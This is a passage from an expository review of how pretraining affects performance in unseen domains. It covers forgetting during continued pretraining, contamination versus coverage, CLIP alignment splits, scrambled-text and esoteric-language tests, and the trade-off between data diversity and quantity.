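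They then labelled each group with its most common source. This label was correct for 87.7% of the sentences, compared with 53.7% when they used word2vec. Many of the mistakes were reasonable. For example, the algorithm put the phrase "Viruses and virus-like organisms", from a legal text, among the medical sentences.

BERT had thus learned to represent differences between domains without domain labels. A sentiment classifier built on BERT can still work when the domain changes, because the vectors can record both that a review is about kitchen goods and that its author is pleased, and the classifier may use only the second fact. Wright and Augenstein's experiments support this, because removing information about the product category from DistilBERT did not improve its accuracy on unseen categories.

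Distances between the groups do give some indication of which domains are similar. Aharoni and Goldberg trained a separate German-to-English translation model on each source and tested it on all five. The medical model scored 18.3 on legal text and 1.9 on the Koran in BLEU, which measures overlap with a reference translation. Across all pairs, the similarity between two sources' average BERT vectors correlated with the translation score at 0.81.

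That correlation includes the five cases where a model was tested on the domain it was trained on. These cases have perfect similarity and mostly high scores, so the correlation across different domains alone may be lower. The result shows that BERT's vectors can help predict where a model will transfer, but the translation models had no pretraining, so it doesn't show whether pretraining improves transfer.

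The vectors are also useful for choosing training data. Using 2,000 sample sentences per domain, the researchers fine-tuned DistilBERT to pick the 500,000 most relevant sentence pairs from a mixed collection of about 1.5 million. Translation models trained on these selections averaged 41.3 BLEU, compared with 40.2 for a model trained on the whole collection and 36.9 for models trained on 500,000 random pairs.

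### Gains and losses in larger models

A higher loss on general text matters less if fine-tuning can undo it. To test this, Arumae, Sun and Bhatia (2020), in *An Empirical Investigation Towards Efficient Multi-Domain Language Model Pre-training*, continued RoBERTa's pretraining on biomedical articles, then fine-tuned it on both biomedical and general tasks. Its average score rose from 74.7 to 75.7 on the biomedical tasks but fell from 88.3 to 84.4 on the general ones. The fall would probably be smaller on a typical set of tasks, because an earlier biomedical model had already deteriorated on most of these general tasks.

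Arumae and colleagues could avoid most of this loss with elastic weight consolidation, which adds a penalty for changing weights that mattered for the original text:

loss = loss on the new text + λ · Σ F_i (θ_i − θ_i*)²

Here θ_i* is the value of weight i before the extra training, and F_i is the average squared gradient of the original loss with respect to that weight. The penalty resembles the curvature formula for forgetting in the previous section, with a separate curvature estimate for each weight. With the penalty, the general average was 87.9 and the biomedical average was 77.3, both higher than with ordinary continued pretraining.

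Recent models also forget, and much of the forgetting is again avoidable. In *Replay on Demand*, Thede, Chen and colleagues (2026) continued the pretraining of several models on German or legal text. The main remedy they studied is replay, which mixes general text back into the training data. The table gives their results for German, and its last column shows the average fall in accuracy, in percentage points, across four groups of general tasks.

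| Model | Training text | Final loss on German | Rise in loss on general text | Fall in task accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | German only | 1.793 | 0.419 | 10.8 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 32% general text | 1.807 | 0.019 | 3.9 |
| Nemotron-30B | German only | 1.812 | 0.437 | 5.0 |
| Nemotron-30B | 32% general text | 1.818 | 0.130 | 2.3 |
| Qwen3.5-35B | German only | 1.777 | 0.483 | 9.1 |
| Qwen3.5-35B | 32% general text | 1.753 | 0.027 | 4.4 |

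Without replay, the largest model forgot about as much as the smallest. Its loss on general text rose by 0.483, which multiplies its perplexity by about 1.6. Replay removed most of the rise in all three models and barely changed the final loss on German. Each result comes from a single run, so the small differences in the German column mean little, but the differences in forgetting are far too large to dismiss for that reason.

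Thede and colleagues also developed a method that decides during training how much general text to replay. It scores a German passage by how much worse the model predicts it than a German specialist does, and a general passage by how much worse the model predicts it than it did originally. The next training step uses the passages with the highest scores. When a 12-billion-parameter model was trained on legal text, its general loss rose by 0.071 with this method and by 0.125 with a fixed 10% share of general text, at the same loss on legal text.

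Models that companies have specialised for real use show milder damage. Harmon, Hochlehnert and colleagues (2025), in *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale*, compared the coding and mathematics versions of Qwen2.5 with the general models behind them. They counted the questions that a model answered correctly before the extra training and wrongly afterwards, correcting for lucky guesses. Forgetting was low to moderate, and somewhat lower in larger models, but the specialised training rarely improved answers on other subjects. Some of the lost answers may still be in the model, since the coding version sometimes answered an ordinary question with computer code.

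Choosing which weights to train can also reduce how much general ability a model loses as it specialises. *ADEPT* (2025) describes a method that trains only 15% of the parameters. The method duplicates the layers least important for general ability, then sets the learning rate for each part of the expanded layers according to how much that part matters for general ability. On mathematics and medicine, it beat ordinary continued pretraining by up to 5.6% in the chosen domain and up to 5.8% on general tasks.

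*The Finetuner's Fallacy* (2026) reports that including a domain's text early in pretraining helps most when the rest of the corpus contains little of it, which matches the link between coverage and gains in older work. The advantage remained when later training used replay, so protecting a model's general abilities does not fully make up for having too little of the domain's text in the original corpus.

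## Test domains that pretraining may already have covered

Extra pretraining on a domain's text helps most when the original corpus contained little of it. By the same reasoning, a model may score well in an "unseen" domain largely because its pretraining corpus already contained plenty of text from that domain. Some researchers have therefore divided test data by what the model had learned in pretraining, while others have built tests that resemble almost nothing in a pretraining corpus.

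### Copied test items and general coverage

A sentiment classifier trained on book reviews might do well on reviews of kitchen products because its pretraining corpus contained the test reviews, possibly with their star ratings. This is called contamination, and it makes the score misleading even for a kitchen retailer, since the model will do worse on new reviews.

The corpus might instead have contained thousands of other kitchen reviews. This general coverage of the domain isn't a problem for the retailer, because next week's reviews will resemble the corpus too. It matters only for predicting scores in domains that the corpus lacked.

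Newly written test items can expose contamination. *EsoLang-Bench* (Sharma and Chopra, 2026) cites a study in which some models scored up to 8% lower on new mathematics problems than on a well-known set of the same kind. But new items of a familiar kind don't show whether pretraining covered the domain itself. To deal with that problem, researchers need to know what the corpus contained or what the model learned from it, or use a domain that the corpus is very unlikely to include.

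### Images that pretraining had already matched to their labels

The most detailed attempt to divide test data in this way concerns images. In *Is Large-Scale Pretraining the Secret to Good Domain Generalization?*, Teterwak, Saito and colleagues (2024) studied CLIP models, which learn from hundreds of millions of captioned images. One network turns an image into a vector, another does the same for text, and training brings each image's vector close to that of its caption. The model can then classify a picture without fine-tuning by checking whether the picture's vector is closer to the vector for "a photo of a dog" or the one for "a photo of a house".

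The researchers fine-tuned such a model on several domains, such as photographs, cartoons and paintings, and tested it on another, such as sketches. They wanted to know which test images it would get right, and compared two predictors:

- **Image similarity** is how close a test image is to its nearest neighbour among the 400 million images in the pretraining data.
- **Alignment** is how close the image's vector is to the vector for its correct label, before any fine-tuning.

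Both use cosine similarity. For an image vector u and a label vector v,

alignment = (u · v) / (|u| |v|)

Teterwak and colleagues found exact copies of some test images in the pretraining data, yet image similarity predicted accuracy only weakly. When they split the test data by similarity, accuracy on the two halves differed by about 6 points on average over five datasets. Alignment was a much better predictor, with accuracy close to zero for some of the least aligned images and close to perfect for the most aligned. A likely reason is that a copy helps only if its caption is informative, and a photograph of a mug captioned "gift ideas", for example, would teach a model little about mugs.

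They then used alignment to divide the test data:

1. They discarded images with alignment below 0.15, because many had the wrong label.
2. They discarded the few images above 0.4, which often contained the label as written text, so a model could read the answer.
3. They split the rest at 0.21, the point where accuracy began to improve markedly.

The table gives average accuracies on the two parts. CLIPood and MIRO are fine-tuning methods that keep the model close to its pretrained state, and MPA averages weights from different points in training. CORAL is the method from *WILDS* that makes features similar across domains.

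| Model | Well-aligned images | Poorly aligned images |
|---|---|---|
| Pretrained model, no fine-tuning | 79.0 | 48.1 |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 71.1 | 47.0 |
| CORAL | 70.6 | 45.8 |
| Head first, then all layers | 72.0 | 47.7 |
| MIRO with MPA | 84.1 | 57.2 |
| CLIPood | 84.7 | 57.1 |
| Fine-tuned on the target domain as well | 91.0 | 75.8 |

Every method did far worse on the poorly aligned images. Teterwak and colleagues conclude that current methods exploit what models learned in pretraining and largely fail to learn new features from the source domains. As in the text experiments, the method that uses domain labels did no better than ordinary fine-tuning.

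Ordinary fine-tuning also made the model 8 points worse on well-aligned images, further evidence that fine-tuning can destroy useful features.

### Whether the poorly aligned images are only harder

Difficult or mislabelled pictures in the second group could also explain these results. The model in the last row of the table helps to check this, because it trained on examples from every domain, including the target. It still scored 15 points lower on the poorly aligned images. CLIPood's scores differed by nearly 28 points, so difficulty could account for more than half of its drop. The rest of the drop varies a great deal between datasets.

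| Dataset | CLIPood, well aligned | Target-trained, well aligned | CLIPood, poorly aligned | Target-trained, poorly aligned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OfficeHome (household objects) | 90.9 | 88.5 | 63.9 | 61.9 |
| PACS (seven classes in four styles) | 97.7 | 97.8 | 87.2 | 92.9 |
| VLCS (four photograph collections) | 92.5 | 93.8 | 80.7 | 92.4 |
| DomainNet (345 classes in six styles) | 78.9 | 81.6 | 33.9 | 48.8 |
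| TerraIncognita (wildlife cameras) | 63.5 | 93.4 | 19.9 | 83.2 |

CLIPood did slightly better than the target-trained model on both the well-aligned and the poorly aligned images of household objects, so its 27-point drop there is not evidence of poor transfer. On wildlife cameras, it scored 63 points below the target-trained model on the poorly aligned images, but it was already 30 points below on the well-aligned ones. Without the wildlife cameras, its average shortfall is 0.4 points on well-aligned images and 7.6 on poorly aligned ones, so the effect remains but is much smaller than it appears from the headline scores.

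Wrong labels explain some of the difficulty. Teterwak and colleagues checked samples of 100 images with alignment between 0.15 and 0.20, which covers most of the second group's range. They found that 12% of labels were wrong for household objects, 11% for DomainNet, 3% for VLCS and none for PACS. For wildlife cameras, 23% were wrong, but the target-trained model scored 83.2% on that group, so wrong labels cannot be the main reason that CLIPood scored 19.9%.

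Many of the remaining images are visually awkward. Except in the wildlife camera images, alignment tended to be lower when the labelled object took up less of the picture. For instance, a street scene labelled "car" may mostly show historic buildings.

DINOv2, a model pretrained on images without captions, showed nearly the same drops on household objects and PACS, although the researchers had made the split with a different model. They attribute this to the two models' similar pretraining datasets. The drops would also be similar if those images were hard for any model.

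A more basic limitation is that splitting images by alignment is close to sorting them by how well the pretrained model could already classify them. Alignment is calculated for the correct label, and the model classifies an image by comparing that same quantity across all the labels. A poorly aligned image may resemble many images in the pretraining data that the model learned badly. The experiment shows that success after fine-tuning depends heavily on what the model learned in pretraining, but it doesn't show how much of that learning came from coverage.

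The methods did learn something from the source domains. CLIPood scored 9 points higher than the unmodified model on the poorly aligned images and 6 points higher on the others. On PACS, fine-tuning helped about as much where pretraining had been weak as where it had been strong. The unmodified model got 160 poorly aligned images and 211 well-aligned ones wrong, and CLIPood corrected 62 (39%) and 70 (33%) of them, respectively.

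### English with the words swapped

Researchers can create text that pretraining hasn't covered by swapping words, an option they don't have with images. In *Identifying the Limits of Cross-Domain Knowledge Transfer for Pretrained Models*, Wu, Liu and Potts (2021) consistently replaced each word in a dataset with another of similar frequency. "The worst titles in recent cinematic history" became "a engaging semi is everyone dull dark". No corpus contains text in which "engaging" means "worst", so what BERT knew about the meanings of these words was useless or misleading.

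They fine-tuned BERT on the scrambled training data and tested it on data scrambled in the same way. Unlike in the usual test of an unseen domain, the model gets labelled examples of the scrambled language, so the experiment shows whether pretraining makes that language easier to learn. For comparison, they trained an LSTM that started with GloVe word vectors. The scores are accuracies or F1, multiplied by 100.

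| Task | BERT, English | BERT, scrambled | LSTM, English | LSTM, scrambled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment | 71 | 65 | 62 | 57 |
| Inference (SNLI) | 91 | 84 | 78 | 72 |
| Whether a sentence answers a question | 91 | 82 | 68 | 62 |
| Paraphrase | 86 | 82 | 72 | 69 |
| Part of speech of each word | 97 | 86 | 85 | 80 |
| Names of people, places and organisations | 95 | 74 | 75 | 61 |

On the first four tasks, which need one label per sentence or sentence pair, BERT did better on scrambled text than the LSTM did on ordinary English. BERT lost 11 and 21 points on the last two, which need a label for every word.

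The size of the drop does not measure how much pretraining helped, because the LSTM's scores also fell only slightly on most tasks. The LSTM probably learned the new words from the labelled data, since starting without GloVe vectors made almost no difference.

Wu and colleagues also trained a BERT with random initial weights on the same scrambled data, which is a better test of pretraining. Pretrained BERT clearly beat it on the classification tasks, and by more in deeper versions of the network. The two models did about equally well on both word-labelling tasks, so pretraining contributed almost nothing there. BERT's lead over the LSTM on those tasks must have come from its architecture or size.

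Pretraining evidently gives BERT something useful that does not depend on the meanings of particular words. Word frequency is a small part of it, because pairing words at random instead of by frequency lowered classification scores by only another 1 to 4 points. The benefit also depends on further training. When the researchers froze BERT and trained only a new final layer on scrambled text, scores fell substantially on three of the four classification tasks.

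Part of the benefit may come from word overlap between sentences. Three of the four classification tasks use sentence pairs, and consistent replacement preserves which words the two sentences share, so BERT could still use that overlap, including the shortcut that HANS exposes. But pretraining also helped on sentiment, the fourth task, which uses single sentences.

### Programming languages that few people use

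Researchers can run a similar test with code, without inventing a language. Sharma and Chopra wrote 80 programming problems that a model can solve in Python or in any of five "esoteric" languages, which are deliberately strange. For example, a Brainfuck program uses eight symbols to move along a tape of numbers and change them, and a Shakespeare program reads like the script of a play. The prompt included full documentation of the language, and a solution had to pass all six of the problem's tests.

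The table gives the best score from any combination of five models and five prompting methods. The repository counts, from May 2026, roughly indicate how much of each language a pretraining corpus might contain.

| Language | Public GitHub repositories | Best score (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Python | 684,596 | 100 |
| JavaScript | 648,084 | 100 |
| Brainfuck | 2,028 | 6.2 |
| Whitespace | 125 | 0 |
| Befunge-98 | 86 | 11.2 |
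| Unlambda | 25 | 1.2 |
| Shakespeare | 11 | 2.5 |

The models solved only problems from the easiest of four levels. Adding three worked examples to the prompt raised scores by 0.8 points on average. In Brainfuck and Befunge-98, most programs followed the grammar, but many did the wrong thing. In the other three languages, 70 to 100% of attempts did not follow the grammar.

Sharma and Chopra attribute the collapse mainly to leaving the training distribution. The problems were not too hard, since the best models solved all of them in Python. But the esoteric languages are awkward to program in as well as rare, and the test can't show how much each factor contributed. Among the five languages, rarity predicts the score poorly. Models did best in Befunge-98, which has only 86 repositories, and scored zero in Whitespace, which has more.

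*Frontier Coding Agents Use Metaprogramming to Adapt to Unfamiliar Programming Languages* (Sharma, Thorat and Chopra, 2026), a follow-up from June 2026, got different results when it gave the same problems to coding agents that could edit files, run commands and test their programs locally. It left out Unlambda because that language's interpreter was too slow. According to *The Metaprogramming Reflex* (2026), a blog post about the study, GPT-5.4 solved 99.7% of the problems across the four remaining languages. Claude Opus 4.6 solved 86.9%, Sonnet 4.6 66.3%, GPT-5.4 mini 32.5%, Haiku 4.5 24.7% and Kimi K2.5 11.3%.

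The first study also tested GPT-5.4, whose best results in these four languages averaged about 5%, so copies of the solutions in its training corpus cannot explain the jump. The difference is that in the first study it had to write the esoteric code directly, with at most five rounds of feedback, whereas the stronger models, working as agents, wrote Python programs that generated the Brainfuck or Befunge-98 code. Their scores dropped sharply when the researchers forbade this.

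The agents thus turned an unfamiliar task into a familiar one. They still had to adapt by working out how each unfamiliar language behaves, but they relied on a language that pretraining had covered extremely well. The low scores in the first study measured how well models write code in unfamiliar languages unaided, and they no longer reflect what a strong model can do with ordinary tools.

In October 2026, OpenAI's *Advancing coding in low-resource programming languages* reported that newer models did better in COBOL, Fortran and Visual Basic, which have much less code and documentation to learn from than Python. OpenAI was working on these languages specifically, so the improvement does not show that broad pretraining alone would have been enough.

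### Learning to write formulas from a known training set

Outsiders can only guess how far a test is from a commercial model's training data. Voigt, Habeck and Giesen (2026), in *Beyond the Training Distribution*, avoided this problem by training small Transformers from scratch on programs from a tiny language. They listed about 7 million programs, each a formula in one variable x built from at most six operations such as addition, multiplication, sine and square root. A model receives 1,000 input-output pairs and must write a formula that reproduces them all.

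They measured how far apart two formulas were in structure (how the operations fit together) and in behaviour (the shape of the curve). They then built three training sets of a million formulas each, spread evenly over structures, over behaviours or over both, so only the variety of the examples changed. The table shows the percentage of first attempts that were correct.

| Training formulas spread over | Test: structures | Test: behaviours | Test: both |
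|---|---|---|---|
| Structures | 18.4 | 13.2 | 15.5 |
| Behaviours | 10.6 | 30.5 | 9.9 |
| Both | 19.5 | 18.9 | 19.3 |

The model trained for variety in behaviour scored about 10% on the two tests that did not match its training, while the model trained for variety in both behaviour and structure scored about 19% on every test. The gain over the model trained for variety in structure is smaller, because that model scored 13.2% on the behaviour test.

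Greater variety also had a drawback. The behaviour-trained model scored 30.5% on the kind of test it was trained for, while the model with the most varied data scored 18.9%.

In a second experiment, the models were trained only on formulas near the centre of one of the two spaces and then tested on the outlying fifth. Unfamiliar behaviour made no difference, with 13.1% correct in both regions, but unfamiliar structure lowered the score from 18.8% to 13.0%. Larger models did not close this gap. The models could combine familiar pieces to produce a new curve but had trouble combining them in new ways. Some of the drop may have occurred because the outlying structures are harder in themselves, which Voigt and colleagues could not rule out because they had no model trained on those structures for comparison.

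On tests that did not match the training data, the formulas the models got right were, on average, closer to a training example than those they got wrong. Voigt and colleagues suggest that models may likewise succeed on coding benchmarks because their training corpora are so large that few problems are far from a training example. Their own models, with at most eight layers, are too small to establish this. They also wrote each formula without working through intermediate steps, which current coding models routinely use.

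### When a network learns the rule

A model can also perform well near its training data because it has learned statistics of individual words instead of the rule behind the task. In *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?*, Li and Webb (2026) studied what determines which of the two a model learns. Their networks saw one example of a pattern and had to complete a second. For example, after "cat dog cat", the sequence "sun moon" should continue with "sun" (the ABA rule), and after "cat dog dog", with "moon" (ABB). The experiments used arbitrary tokens instead of words.

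A network that has learned the rule compares the third word with the first two. But if "cat" appears only in the A position during training, the network can recognise an ABA sequence by seeing "cat" in third place, without comparing any words. It can then succeed by memorising which words are A words.

To tell the two solutions apart, the researchers averaged the network's internal activity at the third word over many ABA examples and over many ABB examples. They then added the difference between the two averages to the network's activity as it processed a new ABA example. If the network represents the rule separately from the words, its answer should flip to the one that ABB would give. The table shows how often this happened when the network first reached high accuracy or finished learning its training set.

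| What the researchers varied | Less varied data | Answers that flipped | More varied data | Answers that flipped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of training examples | 200 | near 0% | 100,000 | 100% |
| Vocabulary | 50 tokens | 0% | 500 tokens or more | close to 100% |
| Number of rules, with 100 tokens | 2 | 5% | 10 | 95% |
| Share of tokens tied to one position | 100% | near 0% | 0% | 98% |

In the first row, both the variety and the number of training examples changed, and networks trained on only 200 examples failed on new sequences of any kind. The other comparisons kept the number of examples constant, so variety alone caused the differences in results.

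Some networks that had not learned the rule still scored well on ordinary tests but failed when the A words and the B words were swapped. This happened with a vocabulary of 100 tokens, each tied to one position. With a much larger vocabulary, networks trained under the same restriction passed the swapped test, presumably because memorising thousands of words is harder than learning the rule.

Longer training eventually had a similar effect to more varied data. Networks with 50 or 100 tokens at first solved the task without using the rule, but many steps later the share of flipped answers rose sharply. BERT's accuracy on HANS likewise kept improving after its accuracy on MNLI had levelled off.

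The architecture mattered much less. Even a plain network without attention, which lets a Transformer compare words, learned the rule when the data were varied enough, though it took about twice as long. These were small networks trained on an artificial task, and they reproduced only part of the mechanism that earlier researchers had found in large language models. But they show that a network with good in-distribution accuracy can have learned either of two quite different solutions, only one of which works in a new domain.

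### Diversity against quantity

Both controlled studies suggest that pretraining corpora should be as varied as possible. Image experiments with real photographs suggest a larger role for quantity. In *On the Connection between Pre-training Data Diversity and Fine-tuning Robustness*, Ramanujan, Nguyen and colleagues (2023) pretrained image networks on different selections of labelled pictures. They then fine-tuned them on about 130,000 photographs from wildlife cameras and measured their effective robustness on photographs from cameras in new places.

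Networks pretrained on 5,000 images were no more robust than networks trained from scratch. With 25,000 images, a fifth of the size of the fine-tuning set, they were already much more robust, and larger numbers helped further. Changing the variety of the images while keeping their number fixed had almost no effect:

- Four times as many classes, with a quarter as many images of each, gave the same robustness.
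- So did drawing each broad class from 4 narrower ones instead of 12.
- Pretraining only on objects gave about the same robustness as pretraining only on animals, even though the task was to identify animals.

The last result counts against a simple version of the coverage hypothesis, since pictures of furniture and vehicles do not cover wildlife. Some resemblance still mattered, because pretraining on computer-generated fractals helped much less than pretraining on photographs, even with ten times as many images. Realistic pictures from an image generator worked as well as photographs at 150,000 images but slightly less well at a million.

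These findings may be consistent with the controlled studies. Even the least varied photo selections contained dozens of kinds of object, whereas Li and Webb used as few as two rules and 50 tokens. Variety may matter a great deal up to some point and little beyond it, as Ramanujan and colleagues suggest.

Adding more pretraining data also seems to stop helping at some point. CLIP models pretrained on up to 400 million captioned images fell on the same line as networks pretrained on ImageNet's 1.3 million images, so the extra data added no effective robustness. Most of the evidence comes from a single distribution shift, which the researchers chose because earlier work had found an unusually large benefit from pretraining there.

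Accuracy in unseen domains, as opposed to effective robustness, keeps rising as pretrained models improve. Naganuma, Hataya and colleagues (2023), in *An Empirical Study of Pre-trained Model Selection*, fine-tuned 100 pretrained image models and found that larger models and larger pretraining datasets both improved this accuracy. The table compares these gains with those from special training methods.

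| Dataset | Older model, ordinary fine-tuning | Older model, best special method | Best pretrained model, ordinary fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| PACS | 88.1 | 89.1 | 96.7 |
| OfficeHome | 62.7 | 64.7 | 87.4 |
| DomainNet | 58.4 | 59.5 | 77.8 |
| VLCS | 76.4 | 77.5 | 82.2 |

The best special method added 1 or 2 points, and a better pretrained model added between 6 and 25. The study doesn't show whether quantity or diversity was responsible, because the larger versions of ImageNet have about ten times as many images and 12 to 22 times as many categories. The best models also had a newer architecture.

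Naganuma and colleagues excluded models pretrained on billions of web images from their main comparison because those images might include the test data. One such collection contains pictures like the sketches in DomainNet. Leaving these models out makes the results easier to interpret, but it also means the main comparison doesn't cover the kind of corpus that developers now use most.

The comparison of BERT with RoBERTa has the same problem in text, since RoBERTa's corpus was larger and more varied. To separate the effects of size and variety, researchers would have to pretrain one model on text from a few domains and another on the same amount of text from many, with no product reviews in either corpus. They would then fine-tune both models on book reviews and test them on reviews of kitchen goods.
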